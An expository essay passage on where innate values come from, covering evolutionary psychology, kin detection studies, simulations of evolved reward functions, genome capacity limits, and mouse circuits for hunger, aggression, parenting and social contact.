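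Carruthers also proposes a more general mechanism, perhaps unique to humans, by which believing that something is good makes it feel better. People enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive. When researchers told children that one invented group was good and another bad, the children's attitudes changed to match, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect. If Carruthers is right, other people can supply much of what a child values. The child would still need an innate tendency to respond to what she believes is good, but this tendency would not determine what she came to value.

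### Whether a cue detector is a concept

The fourth step depends on what counts as a concept. A gull chick needs a circuit that responds to a red dot, but it does not need an idea of a parent or food. Tooby and colleagues described the snake recogniser as "computationally a snake concept, albeit a skeletally specified one", and they used "representation" for anything a computation produces. By this broad definition, the chick also has a concept, and it is hard to deny that some concepts are innate.

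The developmental psychologist Susan Carey has a stricter standard. As Cain explains, Carey thinks infants have an innate concept of an object, which she counts as a concept because nobody can define it in terms of simple perceptions and because the rest of the mind can use it in planning. A detector for long, sinuous shapes would fail the first condition.

A minimal specification is therefore very close to a sensory proxy, and learning fills in the rest. This leaves the symbol grounding problem unsolved. Someone who fears snakes may shudder on hearing that one is in the next room, even though no snake-like shape is in view. The argument from value gives a good reason to expect a starting cue, but it does not explain how the fear spreads from that cue to the learned concept.

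Tooby and colleagues used "innate" to mean only that a trait develops reliably across the normal range of environments for the species. Their conclusion that motivation requires "massive nativism" therefore allows for a great deal of learning.

### Modules and their critics

Philosophers often use "massive modularity" to mean the view that the mind consists of many evolved, specialised mechanisms. The name has caused confusion because the philosopher Jerry Fodor had used "module" for a mechanism that can draw only on its own store of information. Tooby and colleagues accepted the label only in the weaker sense that the brain has far more evolved specialisations than psychologists had traditionally believed.

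In 2000 Fodor objected that innate knowledge and modularity are separate matters. A general learning mechanism could have a lot of innate knowledge, while a reflex could be completely closed off from other information and contain almost no knowledge. Tooby and colleagues were baffled by the idea of a general mechanism with so much innate knowledge. A learner that already knows to avoid open sores is better prepared for a world in which sores are dangerous than for one in which they are harmless, so they would not call it general. The disagreement is partly about the word "general", and Fodor's main point still holds. A single learning process that receives several innate reward signals would satisfy the argument from value without a separate mechanism for each subject.

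Fodor also treated knowing and wanting as separate functions. Tooby and colleagues thought the snake system showed that the two are inseparable, since it has to combine recognition, distance and fear. But separate mechanisms could produce the same result, because the brain might learn about space in one place and use what it has learned to control fear in another.

The neuroscientists Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) raised a different objection in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, arguing that the developing cortex is largely free of structure dedicated to particular subjects. They proposed that activity from the environment guides the growth of connections, so the cortex builds its representations as it learns. They opposed both evolutionary psychology and the theory that development mainly prunes circuits built in advance. One study they cited found that the density of connections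 in the prefrontal cortex of macaques peaks at about two months and does not begin to fall until puberty, which counts against the pruning theory. In the visual cortex, neighbouring cells with different inputs matured almost four weeks apart, but closer together when researchers deprived the animals of normal visual experience.

These findings suggest that experience affects how the cortex grows, but they do not show where an animal's goals come from. Several critics raised this point. *Radical empiricism is not constructive* (1997) objected that a brain like the one in the theory could not act. Demetriou, in *From neural constructivism to cognitive constructivism* (2000), asked what would make a uniform cortex start building different circuits for different subjects. The psychologist Peter Eimas, in a commentary published alongside Demetriou's, pointed out that a network that grows until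 its errors are small needs something to specify the correct outputs. An infant has no outside tutor to do this, so Eimas thought the standard must come from innate constraints. His argument closely resembles the argument from value, with "correct" in place of "good".

By 2001 the two sides may have been closer than their language suggested. In *Constraining constructivism* (2001), Quartz and Sejnowski accepted that learning cognitive skills is feasible only with significant developmental constraints, and they looked for some of these below the cortex. If the innate valuations lie there, the cortex could be as flexible as Quartz and Sejnowski had claimed.

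Cain describes two further difficulties for massive modularity. The first concerns its best-known example, a mechanism for detecting people who cheat in exchanges. Our ancestors lived in small bands whose members depended on one another, so they may have had little reason or opportunity to cheat. The second is that people live successfully in the Arctic and in modern cities, for which no hunter-gatherer on the savannah could have evolved special mechanisms. But a specialised mechanism can still respond to local conditions, which weakens this second objection.

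More recently, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, treat specialisation as a useful working assumption. They observe that biologists had divided the problem of reproducing successfully into topics such as mate choice and social exchange, and that Cosmides and Tooby assumed the mind has a mechanism for each. Natural selection might instead have produced a few powerful mechanisms, such as associative learning, that help with many problems, and these would be just as much a product of evolution. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, for example, proposes an innate "starter kit" that includes social motives, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and general learning abilities. Nettle and Scott-Phillips do not endorse such a short list because they are unsure it could account for everything minds do.

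### How people recognise siblings

Sibling relationships are a good test of whether an area of life needs its own innate cues. Evolution tends to favour animals that help close relatives but do not mate with them, because the offspring of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Nobody can see genetic relatedness, so a brain has to estimate it from other cues.

In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other, an idea now known as the Westermarck effect. The classic tests involved unrelated children raised together. On Israeli kibbutzim, children of similar age grew up in communal nurseries. In Taiwan, some families took in a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) summarises findings that such pairs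 had lower rates of marriage or fewer children within marriage, and higher rates of divorce and infidelity. These are indirect measures of desire, and an arranged marriage may fail for many other reasons.

*Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) studied ordinary families by comparing people's family histories with their opposition to incest. The 2007 study added altruism and a second cue. When the three-year-old girl sees her mother feeding and carrying the new baby, she has a strong cue that the baby is her sibling, because among our ancestors a baby whom a child's own mother nursed was very probably the child's sibling. The baby cannot use this cue to identify the girl, because their mother nursed the girl before the baby was born. The baby has to rely on a weaker cue, how long the two of them live together while their parents look after them. Lieberman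 and colleagues proposed that the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, the "kinship index", and that this estimate controls both helping and sexual aversion.

More than 600 people, mostly young adults, completed questionnaires. The researchers counted the maternal cue as present if a person had lived with a sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a biological mother. They also recorded how long the two had lived together before the person turned 18. To measure altruism, they asked how many favours people had done for the sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. To measure moral opposition, they had people rank 19 offences, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. They measured disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling by both ranking and rating. Nearly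 all the women gave the highest possible ratings, so the analysis of ratings covers only men.

The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each measure. Zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Sample | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 287 sibling pairs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 people | 0.38 | −0.01 |
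| Disgust, by ranking | 243 people | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, by rating (men) | 246 sibling pairs | 0.24 | −0.18 |

When the maternal cue was absent, people who had lived with a sibling for longer were more altruistic towards that sibling and more averse to incest. These relationships were moderate. Time together had a correlation of 0.41 with altruism, so it accounted for about 17% of the variation. When the maternal cue was present, altruism and aversion were high however long the siblings had lived together. Without it, they reached the same level only after roughly 14 to 18 years. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two groups was weakest for moral opposition to incest, which had the smallest sample.

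The maternal cue made time together irrelevant to both helping and aversion. If each cue acted on behaviour separately, their effects should add together, so Lieberman and colleagues took this as strong evidence for a single estimate that combines the cues. Time spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted opposition to incest, but time with a sibling of the same sex did not. Nor did time together predict how generous people said they were in general. These results count against the idea that stable families just produce kinder or more conventional people.

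However, the study could not show that the cues caused the feelings, and nobody recorded what the participants had seen as children. The definition of the maternal cue also includes a belief, certainty about having the same mother. Lieberman and colleagues report that this cue predicted altruism better than either of its two components. They also conclude that time together matters more than what people believe about their relatedness, and their figures support this for sexual aversion.

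Altruism showed the opposite pattern. Among people with older siblings, the correlation between time together and altruism fell to 0.12 once the researchers allowed for beliefs about relatedness, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The correlation between beliefs and altruism was still 0.29 after the researchers allowed for time together. Knowing that somebody is a brother apparently makes people more willing to help him, even if it does little to make the thought of sex with him disgusting. This exception matters here because altruism is the measure closest to caring about a sibling.

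The later evidence is clearer for the aversion than for the details of its mechanism. Nettle and Scott-Phillips report considerable cross-cultural evidence that people tend not to be attracted to those who grew up close to them or in association with the same mother, but add that other features of the social environment can alter the effect.

### Adopted siblings and siblings raised apart

If the theory is right, adopted siblings who grow up together should develop much the same feelings as biological ones, even though they know they are unrelated. The 2007 study included a few people with older step-siblings or adoptive siblings. Time together correlated with altruism at 0.38 in 22 such pairs, and with men's disgust at 0.47 in 16. These results fit the theory, but the samples are tiny.

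A baby adopted at birth would be a particularly useful case. An older child would see her mother caring for the newborn, but the study's definition would count this cue as absent because the children have different biological mothers. The older child's altruism should be high from the start if it depends on seeing maternal care, but grow more slowly if it depends on knowing that the baby is her biological sibling.

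Biological siblings who grow up apart have neither cue, so they should feel little of the usual aversion if they meet as adults, even if they know they are related. The theory also predicts less altruism between them, but the results on belief suggest that knowing they are related might partly make up for this.

Crude rewards could explain part of the altruism. The girl's parents may praise her for being gentle with the baby, and the sisters will share years of games and meals. Such rewards don't explain as easily why sharing those years with a brother would make him sexually repellent, so the aversion probably depends on a more specific innate mechanism.

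But that mechanism cannot rely on a simple shape or sound alone. Many women care for babies, and the cue should count only when the woman is the child's own mother, whom the child has had to learn to recognise. The resulting estimate must then apply to one particular sibling, whom the child must also learn to recognise. Perhaps an early process like imprinting first trains a detector for the mother, and that detector's output, together with the sight or sound of a baby, then helps to train a detector for the sibling.

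## What evolution can write into a genome

If people have an innate mechanism for recognising siblings, it had to evolve, and the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. Both requirements limit what the genome can contribute to human values. Natural selection favours rewards that lead an animal to leave more descendants, but these need not be rewards for leaving descendants. The genome also holds far too little information for a complete wiring plan of the brain.

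### Simulations in which goals evolve

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman let goals evolve in a small simulated world. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was, based on what the agent could sense, including nearby food and its own energy level. The agent inherited this network and could not change it. The action network determined which of the four neighbouring squares the agent moved to. The agent inherited a starting version of this network and then changed it by learning. The change in the evaluation served as the reward signal, so the agent became more likely to repeat moves that raised the evaluation in similar circumstances, and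 less likely to repeat moves that lowered it.

Agents with enough energy reproduced, with occasional mutations, while others starved or were killed by predators. The researchers did not score the agents. An agent whose evaluation network rated predators highly would learn to approach them and probably leave no offspring.

In Ackley and Littman's experiment, populations that could both learn and evolve survived longest, closely followed by those that could only learn. Populations that could only evolve died out much sooner. But the original work included no statistical tests and did not specify the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. Populations with both learning and evolution survived for 1,075 steps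 on average, those with learning alone for 1,015, and those with evolution alone for 837. Agents that moved at random averaged 864 steps.

The original ranking held up, but evolution added only about 6% to what learning achieved alone. Runs of 2,000 steps may be too short for evolution to have much effect. Still, replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added about 200 steps, over three times as much as evolution added. The experiment shows that inherited goals can guide learning, but it is weak evidence that evolving them makes a large difference.

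Ackley and Littman also noticed that the genes for approaching food changed over time. In early generations, nearly all agents inherited an evaluation network that rated nearby food as good, while their inherited actions varied. In later generations, agents uniformly approached food from birth. They no longer needed the evaluation to learn to do so, and it began to vary. Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which a learned behaviour gradually becomes innate because the animals that learn it best leave the most offspring.

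Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated the effect in a simpler model. Each individual had 20 connections, and only one of about a million possible settings was useful. Genes could fix a connection or leave it open, and the individual had 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. Evolution found individuals with all 20 connections correct from birth only when individuals could guess. Mitchell and Forrest add that if something is too easy to learn, there is little pressure for it to become innate. What becomes innate must also stay the same from one generation to the next. Babies have cried in much the same way for a very long time, so evolution could have fixed the sound of crying in the genome, but not a sister's face, which differs from family to family.

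### Why the best reward differs from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward evolution should favour. They defined the best reward function, r*, for a given learner as

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here, r is a rule that assigns a reward to each state the learner can be in. The learner lives in an environment drawn at random from some set, h is the history of its life, and F(h) is the fitness the learner achieved in that life.

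In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners differed from life to life. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

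| State | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows matter most. They penalise thirst itself, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, relief from thirst was so rewarding that agents kept drinking and didn't eat enough.

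With unlimited time, the agent would not need this penalty, because prediction errors would travel back from food to water, as they did from the baby's smile to the creak of the door. But an agent with one lifetime benefits from a reward that helps it learn sooner that water is worth finding. The reward function could not specify where the water was, so each agent had to learn the location.

The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was hidden in two boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward opened boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready when the food arrived, while agents whose reward depended only on fitness had to start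 learning then.

Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every candidate, so their results show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether mutation and selection would produce them. The results still help explain how an animal could come to want things that don't improve its fitness at the time.

### Sex, children and contraception

The same reasoning helps explain why people care about food, sex and children but hardly at all about copies of their genes. Sweetness, touch and a baby's cry arrive early enough to be useful for learning. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. A reward for gene copies in later generations would come even later. Evolution also could not have linked a reward to the concept of a gene, because nobody had that concept for most of history.

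Contraception shows the difference, because couples use it to have sex without having children. Few men donate sperm as often as clinics allow, though a man who cared above all about copies of his genes would.

People disagree about what to conclude from this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, treated it as a failure in 2022. In his view, natural selection optimised people for inclusive fitness, which is roughly an individual's own reproduction plus their effect on relatives' reproduction, but people ended up pursuing other things. What they pursued diverged from inclusive fitness when technology, including contraception, developed very quickly. He and others worry that an AI system trained towards one goal could similarly end up with different goals.

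On the opposing view, selection has favoured different traits at different times and never had a single target. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot made pale ones easy for birds to see, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Selection favoured particular traits, such as dark wings, and fitness measures how strongly it favoured them at a given time. In people, selection favoured several separate desires, including those for sex, having children and looking after them, which people still have. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, through infanticide and neglect. Children are more of a burden to foragers than to farmers, for whom they are an asset, and foragers have had smaller families. If this view is right, contraception has just made an old trade-off easier.

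The experiments with hungry and thirsty agents support part of each view. The best reward was not fitness, so people wanting things other than fitness doesn't show that anything went wrong. But that reward was best only for the worlds where the researchers tested it. If thirsty agents could suddenly eat, the penalty for thirst would send them on pointless trips to the water. Contraception may have changed the human environment in a similar way, at least for sexual desire. On either view, evolution has reliably given people certain values, which is the regularity Turner wanted to explain.

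### How much a genome can hold

A reward function for hunger and thirst needs only four numbers. The human genome has room for much more. It contains about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which has four possible values and so holds 2 bits. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections, even without their strengths, would take 3.7 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

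A genome can specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which ones connect needs only about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. Mammalian genomes are too small for such a table, so they have to specify rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may be an advantage, because it favours general rules over detail that is useful only in particular circumstances. Genomes could have grown larger, after all, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours.

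The genome's capacity limits how much independent detail it can specify, but a short rule can still produce a large, intricate structure. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. The genome's limited capacity therefore doesn't imply that experience must supply most of the brain's structure.

The genome also has plenty of room for small circuits, even without such rules. Suppose an innate circuit has 1,000 neurons, each connected to 100 of the others. Picking out one neuron in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a full list of connections would take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A hundred such circuits would use less than 2% of the genome's capacity. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, but rules would shorten these lists considerably.

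In 2022 Byrnes guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. Describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions of lines. Five thousand lines of 50 characters each would be 250 kilobytes, or about 0.03% of the genome's capacity. Even if Byrnes's guess is a hundred times too low, the circuitry would still fit in the genome.

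The genome is too small to list every synapse, but it could hold a long list of innate rewards as easily as a short one. It could also hold the instructions for circuits that scan for learned concepts, though finding those concepts would be difficult.

### Compressing a network into a genome

Zador used the bottleneck to argue for more innate structure. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Other things being equal, a species that starts life at 98% of its adult ability should outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest.

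But useful behaviour at birth requires rules that produce working circuits, not just a simple grid. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network that performs a task well without any training. They gave each artificial neuron a binary label representing the molecules on its surface. A small "genomic" network took in the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate all the connections of a much larger network.

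The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting strengths. They used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle many times. The table gives the results for recognising images, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Task | Size of large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
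|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million weights | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated connections in the digit network, accuracy fell to chance, so the network depended on the connections' arrangement, not just their typical strength. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold initially played almost as well as a fully trained one. A network controlling a simulated cheetah was harder to compress. At 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran normally from the first attempt, whereas ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding on its back.

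The compressed networks performed better at the start but did not learn faster. Compression also didn't always extract general knowledge. A network that started with the compressed solution for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from random connections. In the photograph network, the early layers were useful for a new task, but the last two layers slowed learning. This fits the idea that a genome can usefully supply general features while experience supplies the specifics.

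Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from real evolution by writing what each large network learned in its lifetime back into its genome. The method also compressed networks by factors of up to a few thousand, whereas fitting a complete plan of the human brain into the genome would require a factor of about 600,000.

Later studies have modeled development more realistically. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range of likely connection strengths instead of a single one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues built a network from copies of one module and used a small generator to produce the connections between them. The number of parameters they had to train stayed almost constant as the memory task became harder, while direct training needed more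 with every added module. With small modules, the generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their connections.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown by simulated development were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. But only 65 random networks were competent, and the two groups also differed in how their connection strengths were distributed. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) addresses the further problem that an animal has to keep functioning while its brain grows.

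These simulations show that compact rules can produce useful innate behaviour, but they do not show which parts of a real brain contain it. Zador's claim that most animal behaviour is innate is compatible with Byrnes's claim that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, because Byrnes's figure is a share of brain volume. Spiders hunt without a cortex, and a small brainstem can hold many innate behaviours.

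### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

The cortex looks much the same throughout, which is one argument that it learns from scratch. Zador notes that visual cortex is wired much like auditory cortex, and that neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. A general learning system might well look like this. Asterisk reports that much of the brain's variety in cell types lies elsewhere, in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

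This evidence is suggestive at best, because cortical areas with similar circuits could still start with different connection strengths. Researchers also disagree about the basic circuit. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* describes the findings on local connections in the cortex as varied and "quite controversial".

A more direct test is to give a cortical area input from a different sense. In the 1980s Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The thalamus then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells there responded to light, and some responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in visual cortex do. In 2000 the group reported that these cells formed a map of angles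 across the auditory cortex. In a behavioural test, when ferrets rewired in one hemisphere were shown a light that only that hemisphere could detect, they responded to it as a light, not as a sound.

So the auditory cortex is not restricted to processing sound from birth, and many of the visual cortex's distinctive properties must come from its input. But the map of angles was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, which suggests that some differences between the areas do not depend on input. The ferret results also do not show whether all cortical areas share some innate circuitry for handling any kind of signal.

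Other experiments show that genes divide up the cortex before the senses can influence it. In mouse embryos, a protein called FGF8 spreads from the front of the developing cortex and helps determine where each area forms. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of FGF8 at the back, and some mice developed a partial second copy of the area that maps their whiskers. In some mutant mice, fibres from the thalamus never reach the cortex, yet the usual regional patterns of gene activity still appear.

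This is strong evidence that the cortex doesn't start out the same everywhere, but Byrnes's hypothesis allows for an innate large-scale wiring plan, which he thinks predisposes each area to learn particular kinds of patterns. He compares the cortex to an artificial network for recognising images. The designers choose which layers connect but set the initial connection strengths at random, so the network has structure before training but can't yet recognise anything.

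Changes in wiring after birth are also hard to interpret, because they could come from learning or from a genetic programme that runs after birth, as puberty does. *Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity* reports that the connections in CA3, a memory circuit in the mouse hippocampus, change substantially after birth, and that this may improve recall, based on a computer model. *Experience modifies the synaptome architecture in the developing and adult mouse brain* argues that genes and experience act on synapses through some of the same molecular machinery, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

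Byrnes's claim depends on whether an area's first outputs are already useful. Zador offers two possible examples. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, but the superior colliculus might produce that preference without the cortex. The other example comes from the hippocampus, which, according to Asterisk, learns from scratch in Byrnes's account. Cells there form a map of an animal's surroundings, and in rat pups a map emerges the first time they explore an open space outside the nest. Zador concludes that the framework for the map is innate and its contents are learned. Very fast learning could also produce a map on a first outing, so this result doesn't refute Byrnes, but it leaves little time for learning from scratch.

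## Circuits for innate drives in animals

Since about 2011, neuroscientists have studied the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes excludes from learning from scratch, in much finer detail because they can switch particular kinds of neuron on or off in a living animal. In optogenetics, they use a virus to give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then control those neurons with light from an optical fibre. Other methods use drugs that affect only modified neurons, or a gene for a toxin that kills the chosen neurons. Earlier researchers passed an electric current through a whole region, which also excited nerve fibres passing through it, so it was hard to tell which cells had caused the behaviour.

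### Hunger and attack

Hunger was one of the first drives that researchers switched on in this way. Some neurons in the hypothalamus make a protein called AgRP. In 2011 researchers found that activating only 800 of these neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the light activated more neurons, or activated them at a higher rate or for longer. They needed no training, and the light made them eat but not drink.

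Later recordings showed that AgRP neurons often fall almost silent before a hungry mouse takes a bite, which raised the question of what keeps the mouse eating. The neurons' earlier activity may be enough. They evidently respond to signs that food is coming, and a mouse presumably has to learn many of those signs. Other researchers reported in 2015 that neurons for hunger and thirst also produce an unpleasant signal from which animals learn, so a single circuit may supply both a drive and a teaching signal.

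Also in 2011, Lin, Boyle and colleagues found neurons with a similar role in attack, which they described in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*. The neurons lie in one corner of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of 16 did so within four or five seconds of the light coming on. Eight control mice with few or no light-sensitive neurons did not react to the light.

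The light had little effect on a mouse that was alone. But when the researchers put an inflated glove in the cage, two of eight mice attacked it while it was still, and six of eight attacked it when it moved. Six of ten mice attacked an anaesthetised mouse while it lay still, and all ten attacked it when the researchers moved it.

The same neurons contribute to ordinary fights. Lin and colleagues used a drug to silence them in 33 males, which then took longer to attack an intruder and spent less time attacking. A quarter did not attack at all. Eight days later, the males were as aggressive as before. Silencing the neurons did not change how soon or how long the males mounted females.

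Stimulating these neurons with light can therefore drive an attack without the brain having identified a rival, and a moving object is usually enough of a target. Recordings gave some idea of what normally triggers the neurons. Many became active as soon as another male entered the cage, before any contact, and most of those that responded only to males fired below their resting rate when the visitor was female. Lin and colleagues suggest that smell is involved.

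Some of these neurons can also drive mounting, so calling them attack neurons would be too simple. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* summarises later experiments on a subset that carries an oestrogen receptor. Weak activation of these cells made males mount, stronger activation produced a mixture of mounting and attack, and the strongest produced attack alone.

### Parenting

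Virgin male mice usually attack pups, whereas virgin females usually look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested how males treated pups after mating. Ten to twelve days after mating, the males still attacked pups. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half behaved like fathers, and at 25 to 27 days all of them behaved like fathers.

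A male that looks after pups before his own are born cannot be recognising his offspring. His care seems to depend on the time since he mated or on something about living with a pregnant female. In the wild, either cue would usually lead him to care for his own young, so this is another case in which a simple cue could take the place of a concept, here the concept of his own offspring.

Virgin male mice's attacks on pups depend on pheromones, chemical signals that mice detect with an organ in the nose. Males with a mutation that disables this organ attacked pups much less, and many retrieved and groomed them instead. Even a virgin male's brain therefore contains a working circuit for parental care, which pheromones from pups normally suppress.

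Wu and colleagues traced that circuit to the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, and in particular to neurons that make a small protein called galanin. When they killed these neurons with a toxin, only 2 of the 14 males that lost more than half of them cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 control males. Virgin females with similar losses retrieved fewer pups, and some attacked pups. Killing a similar number of neurons of another type in the same area had no effect on parenting.

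Activating the galanin neurons with light had the opposite effect. Virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials with the light off. With the light on, they attacked in only 2 of 18 and often groomed the pups at length.

In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) showed that the galanin neurons form several groups that project to different brain areas. Activating the fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps control movement, made mice groom pups more and stopped many virgin males from attacking them, but did not make the mice more eager to cross a barrier to reach pups. Activating the fibres to the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie, made males and females climb the barrier more often, but virgin males that climbed over still attacked the pups. Activating a third set of fibres, to the amygdala,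 had little effect on how mice treated pups but reduced fighting between adult males.

In mice, wanting to reach a pup is therefore separable from treating it gently. Lorenz had inferred something similar from the mallard that rescued a duckling and then attacked it. What looks like one value in an adult animal may be several motives that normally occur together.

More recent studies explain how care begins in females. According to *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, the action of oestrogen and progesterone on the galanin neurons is critical for the onset of parenting. These hormones can permanently change how a neuron works, so pregnancy can prepare a mouse to care for pups she has never met. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* narrows the core of the circuit to the galanin neurons that also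 carry a receptor for the hormone calcitonin.

The galanin results come close to showing that damage to a small circuit can remove one kind of caring and leave the others. Males that lost the neurons moved and fought other males normally, although they mated less. This is hard to explain with the crude-reward view, at least in mice. The results do not distinguish trained detectors from concept-scanning circuits, because either could act through the same neurons. The experiments measured retrieving and grooming, which a mouse might do without valuing the pup's welfare for its own sake.

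### The need for company

Mice seem to need company in much the way they need food. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. When the sisters met again, they spent more time together than usual, and the increase was larger after longer separations. One hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. All six strains tested showed this rebound in social contact, but it was much stronger in some than in others, so genes evidently affect how much company a mouse needs.

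In the medial preoptic nucleus, also in the hypothalamus, one group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and became inactive when its companion returned. When Liu and colleagues activated these "isolation" neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. Activating the neurons for longer before a meeting led to more contact afterwards. Mice also avoided a chamber where light activated the neurons, which suggests that the activity feels unpleasant. Inhibiting the neurons reduced the increase in social contact that follows isolation.

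A second group, the "reunion" neurons, was active when the companion came back. Activating them reduced the rebound in isolated mice, and mice preferred the chamber where these neurons were activated. The reunion neurons inhibit the isolation neurons and also connect to the ventral tegmental area, so they could help produce a reward signal when company arrives. But inhibiting them did not make the rebound larger. Either the method missed many of the neurons or something else also helps end the need for company.

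Liu and colleagues then asked how a mouse detects that it has company. Mice that lived behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, but after three days their rebound was as strong as if they had been alone. Blind mice and mice that could not detect pheromones had a normal rebound. But mice took longer to satisfy their need for contact when a drug dulled their sense of touch.

The researchers therefore tested touch without a companion. Isolated mice ran 30 times through a tunnel that was either bare or lined with soft cloth. Only the cloth-lined tunnel reduced their later rebound. The cloth also inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons recorded and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons.

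This is unusually good evidence for a sensory proxy. The cloth tunnel works much like the bathing suit that provoked Lorenz's jackdaws. But touch may not be the only signal. Isolated mice of one strain preferred the cloth tunnel to the bare one, while those of another did not. In four mice, the reunion neurons also responded more to a returning sister than to an unfamiliar female. Soft touch alone would not explain that difference. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* describes a system that regulates the quality of social contact as well as its quantity, and to judge quality, an animal probably has to learn something about its companions.

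### A lever that predicted salt

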